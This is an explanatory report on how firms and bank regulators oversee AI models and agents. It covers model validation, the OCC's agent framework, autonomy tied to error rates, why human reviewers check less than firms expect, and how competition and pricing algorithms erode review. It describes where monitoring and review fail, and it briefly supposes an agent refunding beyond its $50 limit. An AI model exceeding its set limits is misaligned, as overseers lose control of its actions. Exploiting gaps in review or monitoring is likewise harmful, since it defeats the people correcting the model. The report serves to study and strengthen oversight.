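Switching a model off does not undo its past decisions. The coat shop can restore yesterday's price in a minute, but Zillow could not easily back out of its agreements to buy houses, and a dismissed worker may have taken another job. The harder a decision is to reverse, the stronger the case for testing it beforehand and introducing it gradually, in a few branches at first or with a daily spending limit.

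### The rulebook for banks

Banks have the most developed written guidance on this work, because they have long used models to approve loans, value investments and estimate risk. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 11-7. It covered a model's inputs, calculations and reports, whether the bank had built the model or bought it. The agencies also recognised that a sound model can do harm if the bank uses it for something it was not designed for.

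Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed and objective people who can get a model changed. The OCC's version explained that this takes incentives, competence and influence. In a retail chain, an analyst whose bonus depends on launching the pricing model has little incentive to find fault with it. A store manager may see that the prices are odd but lack the technical competence to find out why. A junior analyst may find the fault but lack the influence to delay the launch. The chain has effective challenge only if the same person or team has all three. The people who use a model cannot provide effective challenge alone, partly because they seldom question results that favour them.

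For the same reason, the guidance generally called for validators who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was found valid. Developers could do some of the testing if an independent person reviewed it critically. Banks were to review each model at least once a year and keep an inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. If some data turn out to be wrong, a bank can use the inventory to find every model that depends on them.

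The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC rescinded its copy of the 2011 text the same day in a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new guidance keeps effective challenge, testing against real outcomes, monitoring and the inventory, but it is looser. The agencies dropped the annual review and let the timing depend on the model. They still want challengers to be independent enough to stay objective, but they judge validation by its rigour rather than by where the validators sit in the organisation. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

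Much of the new text is about matching scrutiny to a model's importance. A bank should give most attention to models that affect large sums or serve an important purpose, such as managing its financial risks. If it urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. The definition of a model excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, and also rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would probably also exclude software like Knight's router, which sent orders but estimated nothing, so a firm that copied only the rules for models could leave its execution systems unchecked.

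### How bank regulators treat generative AI and agents

The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks were to rely on their general risk management for such systems. The OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

The OCC (2026) then published a separate framework for its examiners on 4 November. It uses "Super Intelligence", the term the US government had adopted in place of "artificial intelligence". The framework ties the strength of a bank's controls to the harm a failure could do and to how much the system may do by itself. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may therefore need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to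 assess themselves against it, as Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out.

Some of the usual tests are less reliable for agents. An agent can take different actions in response to the same request, so one correct response proves little. A tester would have to run a single refund request about 300 times without an error to show that the agent mishandles it less than 1% of the time. An agent's behaviour can also change when its supplier updates the underlying model or someone rewrites its instructions. Steptoe reports that, for this reason, the OCC thinks validating an agent only once may not be enough.

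The OCC suggests defining an agent's purpose in terms a bank can test, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, "Refund up to $50 on orders from the past 30 days and pass all other requests to a person" can be tested, while "Handle refunds sensibly" is too vague. If the agent then refunds $80, the bank may treat this as a control failure even if the customer deserved the money, because the agent exceeded its limit and the next payment might be less deserved.

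An agent can also do harm while every technical indicator looks normal. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) lists safeguards the OCC has in mind for this, including restricted permissions, limits on how fast an agent can act, and circuit breakers that halt it automatically. Another National Law Review article, *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), adds records detailed enough to reconstruct what an agent did and procedures for reversing it.

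### What validation cannot settle

The Federal Reserve's 2011 letter defined validation as verifying that a model performs as expected, in line with its design objectives and business uses. A validator who doesn't question the objective can approve a model that effectively optimises for the wrong one. For example, experienced workers may leave under a staffing model that minimises wages, even if it forecasts customer numbers accurately, satisfies every constraint and produces cheaper schedules than the old ones in a randomised trial.

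A trial can reveal some of this if the firm also measures outcomes that the objective omits, such as resignations, returns and complaints. But someone has to think to measure them, and resignations may come after the trial has ended. The firm must still judge how many resignations a given saving is worth, much as Zalando had to choose α, and validators can question that judgement only if their remit covers it.

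Independent validators may also repeat the developers' mistakes. Suppose a shop sells out of medium coats every Tuesday. Its records show 20 sold each week, though 35 customers wanted one. The developers' model forecasts demand of 20, and so does the model the validators build from the same records. Both match the recorded sales in a back-test, although they underestimate demand by 15 coats a week.

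If the developers miss one serious fault in ten and the validators independently miss one in ten of those that remain, one fault in 100 survives. If the validators share the developers' data and assumptions, they may miss exactly the same faults, in which case one in ten survives. Validators can reduce the overlap by collecting some of their own evidence, for example by standing in the shop and counting customers who leave without a medium coat. In both versions of their guidance, the regulators similarly warned that several models can fail together if they rely on common data or methods.

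Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) includes "LLM-as-a-judge", in which one language model assesses another's output, among the tests in the OCC's framework for generative and agentic systems. A firm can check thousands of outputs this way at little cost. But if both models learned from similar text, the judge may accept the errors that an AI agent tends to make, so the firm needs to compare a sample of the judge's assessments with those of a competent person.

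### Tying autonomy to measured error rates

Some recent proposals would give a system more freedom as evidence of its reliability builds up. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes levels of autonomy for AI working in teams, with numerical criteria for checking a task less closely when it goes well and more closely again when it goes badly. Bara demonstrates the framework on an invented scenario and leaves trials in real organisations to future work, so there is no evidence yet that teams using it make fewer mistakes.

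Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, goes further and tests a policy for adjusting autonomy, though only on artificial data and a replay of past markets. In Dixon's model, the firm blends the AI's recommendation with one from a method it has already validated:

decision = w × AI recommendation + (1 − w) × validated recommendation

The weight w, between zero and one, sets how much the AI's recommendation counts. If the AI recommends $60 for a coat, the validated method recommends $80 and w is 0.25, the price is $75. The firm raises w as the evidence for the AI improves and lowers it as the evidence weakens or the risk grows. The AI's own statement of confidence does not prove that it is reliable. Blending works for prices and investments but not for choices such as whether to hire someone. For those, the firm would have to adjust which cases the AI may decide.

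Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones, including a fixed weight and a version modelled on SR 11-7. The policy scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a simpler rule that pulled decisions straight back towards the validated method did better when the AI was persistently poor. The policy had an advantage because it was designed to maximise the score, a measure of governance quality that Dixon defined. Replaying history is a fairer test for a small investor, whose trades barely move the market, than for a shop, whose customers react to its prices. Neither test involved a firm whose staff had to make the policy work.

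The OCC's framework also varies control with autonomy, but it starts from the possible consequences of failure rather than a measured error rate. This makes sense for rare disasters, since an agent can have an excellent record over 3,000 payments and still make a ruinous error on the next. The framework includes four illustrative risk levels, and Greenberg Traurig notes that it prescribes neither a scoring formula nor fixed controls for each level.

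The number of decisions a firm can check limits any scheme that relies on error rates. Suppose a firm checks 20 of an agent's decisions every working day and will let it act alone once it can show that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%. That takes 3,000 checks without an error, or 150 working days. If the supplier changes the underlying model every 40 working days and the count has to restart, the firm never gets beyond 800 checks, which can only show that the rate is below about 0.4%. It would have to check more decisions each day, freeze the version it uses or accept a weaker standard.

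Letting an agent retake the test also weakens the standard. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 decisions. If the firm repeats the test every month until the agent passes, the agent has about a 45% chance of passing within a year. If the firm then stops checking the promoted agent's decisions, it no longer knows the agent's error rate and may lack the evidence to justify reversing the promotion. The firm therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of decisions at every level of autonomy, including the highest.

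## Why people check less than the firm expects

Even a well-tested model makes errors, and many firms rely on a reviewer to catch them by checking individual outputs. The reviewer has limited time and may bear little of the loss if an error gets through. How much she checks depends on what a check is worth to her, which can be far less than it is worth to the firm.

### Formal and real authority

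The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole introduced the distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, actual control over decisions, in a 1997 article. Whoever knows most usually has real authority. Suppose the coat shop's owner has the right to choose next winter's coats, but only the buyer has visited the suppliers. If a random choice would probably lose money, and the buyer's taste is close enough to the owner's, the owner does best to approve whatever the buyer proposes. The owner could regain real authority by visiting the suppliers herself, but that would take time, and the buyer might do less research if she expected to be overruled.

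Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapt this model to a firm with both an employee and an AI, and ask which should have the final say. The firm has several possible projects. One is best for the firm and another is best for the employee, but at first nobody knows which is which. Either would be better than doing nothing, but the rest are bad enough that nobody would choose at random.

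The firm first gives the final decision to the employee or the AI. The employee then decides how hard to investigate the projects, which costs her effort. The AI has a fixed chance of finding out what the projects are worth, costs nothing to run and always favours the firm's best one. Whichever side lacks the final decision reports what it has found, and the other side chooses. The firm's expected gain is:

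if the employee decides: e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B

if the AI decides: E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB

Here B is what the firm gains from its best project, and α is the fraction of B the firm gains from the employee's favourite project. E is the AI's chance of finding out, and e is the employee's chance.

The employee's effort depends on whether she or the AI makes the decision. She has less reason to work when the AI decides, because her work then matters only if the AI finds nothing. If she decides, her work can get her the project she prefers, but she still puts in less effort as the AI improves because she can fall back on its suggestion.

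Suppose the best range of coats would earn the shop $100,000 and the buyer's favourite range would earn it $90,000. The buyer values the shop's best range half as much as her favourite. The burden of effort on her rises with the square of e. Without an AI, she would work hard enough to succeed 80% of the time.

| AI's chance of success | Buyer's chance, if the AI decides | Shop earns | Buyer's chance, if she decides | Shop earns |
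|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 80% | $72,000 |
| 20% | 64% | $66,100 | 72% | $70,400 |
| 60% | 32% | $71,500 | 56% | $76,800 |
| 90% | 8% | $90,700 | 44% | $90,000 |

If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, the shop earns about $5,300 more by leaving the decision with the buyer than by giving it to the AI. She sometimes picks the wrong range from the shop's point of view, but she investigates far more when the decision is hers. The shop gains by letting the AI decide only when the AI is very reliable. An AI that succeeds 20% of the time leaves the shop worse off than having no AI, because it discourages more useful work than it contributes.

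For the same reason, a firm may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. Athey and her co-authors also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid accepting them. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) gives Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. If an unbiased system would choose someone else, they may read every application to make a case for their own candidate. The firm gets more effort, but the managers put it into defending the bias the firm wanted to remove.

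Athey and colleagues' case for a worse AI depends on the firm being unable to pay the employee for careful work, because they consider only who gets the final decision. A firm that can pay for careful work has less reason to weaken its AI. Their AI also either finds the answer or reports nothing, so the employee knows when the firm needs her work. A pricing model instead produces a price for every coat, and the reviewer has to find out which prices are wrong.

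### When a check is worth the trouble

A reviewer who weighs only her own costs and benefits will check an output when:

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output is wrong, q is the chance that a check finds the error, L is her loss from an uncaught error, and c is the value of the time and effort she spends on a check. L might include a smaller bonus or an awkward conversation with her boss. Suppose q is one half, L is $500 and c is $8.

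| Model's error rate | Value of a check to the reviewer | Does she check? | Outputs still wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $10.00 | Yes | 2% |
| 3% | $7.50 | No | 3% |
| 2% | $5.00 | No | 2% |
| 1% | $2.50 | No | 1% |

The reviewer stops checking when the model's error rate falls below 3.2%, because checking is no longer worthwhile. If the firm cuts the rate from 4% to 3%, more errors therefore reach customers. If it halves the rate from 4% to 2%, customers see as many errors as before, and the improvement only saves the reviewer's time.

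The firm may want a reviewer to keep checking when she would rather stop. If an uncaught error costs the firm $2,000, checking an output with a 2% chance of error is worth $20 to the firm, well above the $8 cost of the check. But the reviewer bears all of the cost of checking and only a quarter of the loss from an error, so by her own reckoning she is not careless to stop.

She also has to estimate p, often from the results of her own checks. If the true error rate is 2% and she catches half of the errors she looks at, she has a 37% chance of finding nothing in her first 100 checks. She could then reasonably conclude that the model rarely makes mistakes.

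*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives a rule of the same form. Its "verification surplus" is the chance of an AI error, times the chance of detecting it, times the worker's benefit from correcting it, minus the effort of checking. A worker who finds an error has to redo the task, which takes effort and may fail, so finding an error is worth less to her if she is slow or unreliable at the task. She also chooses how hard to check, and she finds fewer errors with each extra minute.

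Their worker can also do the whole task by hand. In their example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to her, and 26 more to her employer. If she is too poor at checking for it to be worthwhile, handing the task to the AI loses her 10% of 14, or 1.4 units, on average, and saves her the effort of doing it. A small increase in that effort, from 1.3 units to 1.5, can therefore move her from doing the whole task herself to delegating it without checking. At 1.5, delegating loses her employer 2.6 units on average through extra failures and saves it only 0.45, because the employer bears 30% of her effort.

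A better AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, the worker loses only 0.7 units by delegating, so she also hands over the task that takes 1.3. The success rate on that task falls from 75% to 70%, even though she has judged the AI's quality correctly. A worker who checks well would catch many of the AI's errors, and her employer would gain.

This is a theoretical result, and Huang and colleagues use real data only to show how a firm could estimate the quantities in their model. In one example, a clinician reading chest X-rays alone matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of 38 cases. With the AI's output available, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The difference in accuracy is two cases, so it could easily be due to chance.

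*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the conflict of interest more simply. A worker delegates blindly as long as the expected loss to the organisation is smaller than the effort she saves. If a report takes $20 worth of her effort and the AI's mistakes would cost the firm $15 on average, she delegates. She takes the firm's loss into account, but she still delegates more than the firm would like, because its calculation leaves out her effort.

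### More outputs than hours

Some reviewers don't have time to check everything, even if each check is worthwhile. A reviewer who receives 400 outputs a day and needs two minutes to check each one would need 13 hours and 20 minutes. In eight hours without a break, she can check 240. If 4% of the outputs are wrong and each check has a 50% chance of spotting an error, checking 240 at random would catch about five of the day's 16 errors. If she instead spent 72 seconds on every output and her chance of spotting an error fell to 30%, she would still catch about five.

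A firm that counts approvals would see 400 reviewed outputs in the second case and might think its review was complete. Checking also becomes more of a burden during the day, because the 241st check means staying late. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that firms need to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answer the AI marked badly, or to concentrate on students near a grade boundary. The workshops were small and explored what people needed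 from the software, so they are better evidence of how the work felt than of how many errors people miss.

Faas and colleagues started from four conditions for effective oversight identified in earlier research. The overseer must be able to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of her own conduct (not exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly. A firm can meet the first condition by adding an override button, but a reviewer facing 400 outputs may still be too tired, poorly informed or discouraged to use it well.

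### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias skips even checks that would be worth her while. The firm can't tell her apart in its records from a reviewer who has worked out that checking isn't worth the effort, though the two may need different remedies. A larger reward for finding errors should lead the reviewer who weighs the effort to check more, but it may do little for the biased reviewer, who doesn't expect to find any.

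Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* begins with a model in which people are unbiased. A recruiter sees an AI's estimate of the chance that an applicant is good, and can investigate to find out for certain. If she values the effort of investigating at a tenth of a correct decision, she investigates whenever the estimate is between 10% and 90%. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 applicants an 85% chance. She investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If a more precise AI gives each of 100 applicants a 95% chance, she accepts them all without investigating, and about five of those decisions are wrong. She is still better off, because investigating all 100 would have taken as much effort as ten correct decisions are worth to her. The extra mistakes are a problem only for a firm that values correct decisions more than she does.

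To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. Each read 44 job applications, the first 12 for practice, and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. He told recruiters how accurate their AI was and paid them a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

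Recruiters with the 75% AI followed it less often than those with the 85% AI and spent more time on each application. They were also slightly more accurate. The difference was statistically significant on a scale that gave more weight to confident decisions, but not on the plain measure of right and wrong decisions. Both groups did better than recruiters without an AI.

"Asleep at the wheel" is a misleading description of the recruiters, given their scores. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reads the results as 72.3% accuracy with no AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the better AI would have scored about 85%. To score only 74.4%, recruiters must have rejected correct recommendations in more than a tenth of cases. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that people put in less effort when they think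 an AI is good, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse, because most of the lost accuracy came from overriding good advice.

Collins also points out that Dell'Acqua described the AI differently to the two groups, telling one that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could have affected effort as much as the percentages did. If so, a firm could keep its better AI and describe it more soberly. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would show the same difference in accuracy, though he is more hopeful about the results on time and effort. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article on AI and teamwork, still cites the study as a 2022 working paper.

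### When the firm calls an AI an employee

Reviewers may also check less if they feel an error would be someone else's fault. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Wiles works at Boston University and her co-authors at Boston Consulting Group's research institute.

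In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. All managers saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly told them that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers.

The main measure was an accuracy score from 0 to 1, which combined the share of errors a manager found with the share of her flags that were real errors. Across the whole sample, the labels made almost no difference. The average score was 0.48 with the AI label and differed by less than 0.01 with the other two.

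The effect appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. In that group the score was 0.44 for the AI tool and about 0.07 lower for the AI employee, a fall of 16%. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for MIT, calls this a reduction in "monitoring intensity", but the score measured how accurately managers reviewed, not how long or how hard they worked. When dividing 100 points of accountability, these managers also gave themselves about nine fewer and the AI about eight more.

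If that shift also reduces L, the reviewer's loss from an error, from $500 to $400, a check pays only if the error rate is above 4%, instead of 3.2%. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the label to naming a spreadsheet Steve. After a while, its user may believe that Steve made the mistake.

The subgroup result needs more support before a firm relies on it. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 of them saw each label. Managers in the subgroup had also not joined these organisations at random, although Wiles and colleagues found that differences in industry, company size and AI use did not produce the same pattern. Some of the effect could also come from familiarity, because managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while the others read that ALEX-3 or Alex had reported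 to them for six months.

Managers in the subgroup also asked more often for a second reviewer. In one version of this choice, they earned money for asking if they had found less than half of the errors and lost money if they had found more. With the AI tool, 50% asked, and the share was 22 percentage points higher with the AI employee. Wiles told HCAMag that these managers were passing the job on. But most managers should have asked, because the average manager in the AI tool group found only 41% of the errors. The AI employee label brought the subgroup's requests closer to what their results justified, so part of what looks like shirking may have been a fair judgement of how badly the review had gone.

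These managers found only 41% of the errors, even though they knew they were reviewing, had nothing else to do for 20 minutes and regularly reviewed documents like these at work. For most firms, this low rate matters more than the effect of the label.

### Why people also reject good advice

The recruiters who overrode a better AI showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to that of an algorithm that does better. Dell'Acqua traces research on it to the 1950s. The best-known result comes from a 2015 article by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when avoiding them is an error. Dixon cites this work alongside studies of people who rely on algorithms too much, and notes that the way a firm presents a recommendation also affects how people use it.

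Several conditions help explain which tendency prevails. One is how easily people can see the model's errors. A manager who finds a coat priced at $6 may distrust the next hundred prices, but she may never notice prices that are $5 too low and so keep trusting the model, even if those small errors cost the firm more in total.

People also check less when accepting a recommendation takes less effort than changing it. Managers who must act to accept one, as Zara's did every week, have already stopped to think about the decision. In default mode, doing nothing counts as accepting, so a busy manager appears to trust the model completely. The hotel managers who could copy a price with one click, but had to open another screen to change it, were in a similar position.

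Experience seems to make people more likely to reject a model's advice. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than the others with the AI that was 75% accurate, but worse with the one that was 85% accurate. They also did worse with the AI that was always right, even though he had told them it was. Their habit of thinking for themselves helped only when the advice was poor enough to need correcting.

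Difficult tasks can lead people to rely too much on a model. Huang and colleagues cite research in which workers relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them. Some store managers likewise deferred to an ordering system when its forecasts were least precise.

One reviewer can therefore approve most outputs without reading them and still overrule the model too often on the few she does read. The firm can't detect this from her override rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 recommendations, ten of them wrong, and each overrides ten. The first corrects eight wrong recommendations and spoils two right ones, which leaves four errors. The second corrects one and spoils nine, which leaves 18. The firm has to measure separately how often a reviewer overrides wrong recommendations and right ones.

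Aversion can even improve decisions. In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underestimates the AI chooses better because she investigates applicants she would otherwise have accepted. But Dell'Acqua assumes that a recruiter who investigates is always right. The recruiters he studied were right about three quarters of the time, so distrusting an AI that was right 85% of the time made their decisions worse.

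### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who no longer does the work herself may slowly lose the ability to judge it, which lowers q, her chance of spotting an error, in the checking rule. With an error rate of 4%, a loss of $500 per missed error and a cost of $8 per check, checking pays only if she can spot at least 40% of errors. If q falls from 50% to 39%, she stops checking, gets even less practice and becomes still less likely to notice errors. The firm may see no change in her approvals, because she was already approving nearly everything.

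It is harder to say how quickly skills decline in firms. Dell'Acqua argues that delegating too much can wear skills away, and cites Matthew Beane's 2019 research on how surgeons learn to operate with robots. But his own recruiters worked for about an hour, too short a time to test this. The abstract of his paper says that recruiters with the weaker AI improved as they went along, but the paper reports only minimal differences in accuracy between the first and second halves of the main task. The model by Huang and his co-authors treats each task separately and holds skill fixed, so it can't show a decline either.

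New staff may be a bigger concern than experienced ones. An experienced buyer who switches to reviewing prices can draw on years of setting them herself, but the firm will eventually have to replace her with someone who has only ever reviewed them.

### Changing what a check is worth

Most remedies for weak review change one of the quantities in the checking rule. Planted errors raise p. Suppose the model's error rate is 2% and the firm adds two wrong outputs to every 100, with the same consequences for the reviewer if she misses a planted error as if she misses a real one. The value of a check to her rises from $5 to $10, so she checks, and the rate of real errors that get through falls from 2% to 1%. The firm gets some of the benefit of Athey's less reliable AI without the harm, because it knows which errors it planted and can remove them before they take effect.

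The extra checks cost $8 each, so 100 of them cost $800 and catch one real error on average. Planting errors is worthwhile only if a real error costs the firm more than $800. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. If the firm always plants a price with a missing digit, the reviewer will learn to look for missing digits.

A firm can also ask for written reasons, but asking only when someone overrides the model makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. In the example with a 4% error rate, the reviewer would stop checking once each written reason cost her more than $100 in time and awkwardness. A smaller burden could still deter her from overriding when she is only fairly sure the model is wrong. Asking for a reason with every approval as well avoids this bias, but one minute for each of 400 outputs would take nearly seven hours. The firm could instead ask for reasons on a small random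 sample of both approvals and overrides. Wiles and colleagues cite research showing that people examine information more carefully when they expect someone to evaluate their judgement, so written reasons are more likely to help if someone reads them.

Rotation mainly preserves reviewers' ability to spot bad outputs. A reviewer who spends one day a week setting prices by hand stays in practice and keeps a fresh sense of what a sensible price looks like, but she checks a fifth fewer outputs. If reviewers move between products instead, a newcomer may question a pattern that her predecessor had stopped noticing, but she will not yet know where the model tends to go wrong.

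Paying for checks reduces c. A payment of $4 per check would make checking worthwhile at any error rate above 1.6%. In Huang and colleagues' model, such payments lead more workers to check, provided that the employer can observe the checking. In practice, a firm may see only that someone opened a file and left it open for two minutes, and it could end up paying for that.

Wiles recommends raising L by giving every AI agent a named human owner who answers for its mistakes, though her experiment did not test this. Naming an owner might restore the sense of responsibility that the AI employee label weakened, but an owner with 400 outputs a day still wouldn't have another five hours to check them. The owner may also become too cautious about overriding the model if the firm blames her more for a failed override than for a model error she let through.

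Choosing which outputs to check may help more than motivating the reviewer. Suppose that of the 400 daily outputs, 100 have a 10% chance of being wrong and 300 have a 2% chance, again giving 16 errors on average. If the reviewer checks only the risky 100, she needs 3 hours and 20 minutes and catches five errors on average, slightly more than she would in eight hours of random checks. Each of these checks is worth $25 to her, so she has a reason to do them properly. However, the firm has to know which outputs are risky, and it still needs some random checks.

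For simple prediction tasks such as Dell'Acqua's, Collins would remove the recruiter. This makes sense when the recruiter has the same information as the model and her overrides reduce accuracy, but less so when she sometimes learns something the model cannot, for example in an interview. Removing her also leaves the firm dependent on its tests of the model as a whole.

A firm can test a remedy on its own staff by assigning reviewers to it at random and counting the planted errors they catch. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 41% to 50%, it would need about 490 planted errors in each group. With eight a day in each reviewer's queue, three reviewers per group would need about 20 working days, or longer if reviewers differ a lot in skill. The firm would also need to count the correct outputs that reviewers change, since reviewers who become suspicious of everything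 could catch more errors and still make worse decisions overall.

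## What competition does to human review

One argument holds that competition leads firms to cut human review, even when their managers value it, pay reviewers for careful work and give them enough time. Review costs money and delays decisions, so a firm that drops it can take business from its rivals by charging less or acting sooner. The errors a reviewer would have caught do the firm little immediate harm, because they come to light months later or hurt customers and workers instead. Each firm therefore cuts review, although all would be better off if they all kept it.

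### Two shops that would both rather keep reviewing

Suppose two competing coat shops each use a pricing model. Each shop can have a manager check the model's prices before they take effect, or it can automate and apply them without review. The table shows one shop's profit, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival reviews | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Shop reviews | 10 | 6 |
| Shop automates | 12 | 8 |
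| Shop automates and bears a liability cost of 3 | 9 | 5 |

Without the liability cost, automating earns the shop 12 instead of 10 if the rival reviews, and 8 instead of 6 if the rival automates. Whatever the rival does, the shop earns more by automating, and the same is true of the rival. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both automate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept reviewing.

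If automating carries a liability cost of 3, such as the compensation a shop expects to pay customers, both shops switch to reviewing. Automating now earns a shop 9 when reviewing would earn 10, or 5 when reviewing would earn 6. Any liability cost above 2 would have the same effect, because a shop gains only 2 by automating.

The profits in the table could arise as follows. Dropping review saves a shop 1 in wages, costs it 3 in uncaught errors and wins it 4 of profit from a rival that still reviews. A shop automates when:

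wages saved + profit won from the rival > own cost of errors + liability

Without liability, a shop that drops review gains 5, made up of the 1 it saves on review and the 4 it wins from its rival, and loses the 3 that review would have prevented. For the two shops together, review is good value, because each spends 1 to prevent 3 in losses. A shop drops review only to win the 4 from its rival, and if both drop it, neither gains the 4.

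### What the result depends on

The result depends most on how much business a firm wins by skipping review. If the shop won only 1 from its rival instead of 4, it would keep reviewing. An online retailer that skips review and so changes its prices an hour sooner may win customers that day. A shop that stops checking its staff schedules saves its manager a little time, but shoppers won't switch to it for that reason.

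The outcome also depends on who bears the cost of errors. If customers bore the whole cost of 3, each shop would make 11 when both automated, and neither would want to go back to reviewing. The conflict would then be between the shops and their customers. These shops would oppose a law requiring both to review, which shops in the original dilemma should welcome.

The game also assumes that the shops choose only once. If they choose again every month, a shop that drops review gains 2 until its rival follows, and then makes 2 less each month than if both had kept reviewing. Fear of that response could keep both reviewing. But each shop would have to notice when the other stopped, and seeing a rival's prices doesn't show whether anyone checked them.

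Human review has to catch enough errors to justify its cost. If the losses it prevented were only half the wages spent on it, even a shop with no competitors would drop it. A decline in review is therefore not enough evidence that competition caused it.

### How a fast algorithm can raise prices without collusion

Pricing is a good test of the argument because speed matters and prices leave a public record. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains that pricing software lets a retailer commit to a rule for a while and change prices faster than an analyst could. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers respond automatically to their rivals' price changes. They also showed in a mathematical model that even simple algorithms can raise prices among firms that are still competing. Competition authorities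 usually assume that firms choose their prices at the same moment. MacKay and Brown told the British authority in a letter that algorithms break that assumption and can produce higher prices "without the need for collusion".

Suppose the two coat shops share 200 customers, each of whom will buy one coat. At equal prices, each shop gets 100 customers, and every dollar of difference moves two customers from the more expensive shop to the cheaper one. Each coat costs the shops $30. If both set their prices on Monday for the week, each charges $80 and makes $5,000. Neither gains by charging more, because a shop that charged $82 while the other stayed at $80 would sell 96 coats and make $4,992.

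Now suppose one shop buys software that instantly sets the most profitable price given what the other shop charges. If the slow shop charges $82, the software moves to $81. The slow shop then sells 98 coats instead of 96 and makes $5,096, so raising its price is now worthwhile. Its best price is $105, and the software responds with $92.50.

| How the fast shop sets its price | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
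|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday, like its rival | $80 | $80 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Instant best response | $105 | $92.50 | $5,625 | $7,813 |
| Committed rule | $120 | $100 | $5,400 | $9,800 |

Prices rise this much partly because everyone in the example buys a coat at any price. If some people went without, the increase would be smaller.

Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, found that a firm whose software is faster and can hold to a rule over several periods can raise prices substantially, even if its rival considers only short-run profit and cannot collude. The committed rule in the coat example illustrates this. The software charges $100 as long as the slow shop charges at least $120, and $60 otherwise. The slow shop makes $5,400 by charging $120 and at most $3,200 (at $70) by charging less, so it chooses $120 without having agreed to anything.

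A human reviewer would weaken this rule. If the slow shop charged $70, the fast shop would make $3,600 at the rule's price of $60 but $4,050 at $75, so a manager reviewing the price would be tempted to override it. If the slow shop expected her to override it every time, it could charge $105 and make $5,625, and the fast shop's profit would fall from $9,800 to $7,813. The fast shop therefore earns more by keeping her out of the decision, even if each override would raise that day's profit.

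This example supports the claim that a firm can gain by dropping review, but not that its rivals must follow. The slow shop also makes more than the original $5,000. If it bought equally fast software and the two shops went back to choosing on equal terms, both would charge $80 again and it would lose the gain. Customers lose in this example because they pay an average of $106 for a coat under the committed rule, instead of $80.

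### Petrol stations in Germany

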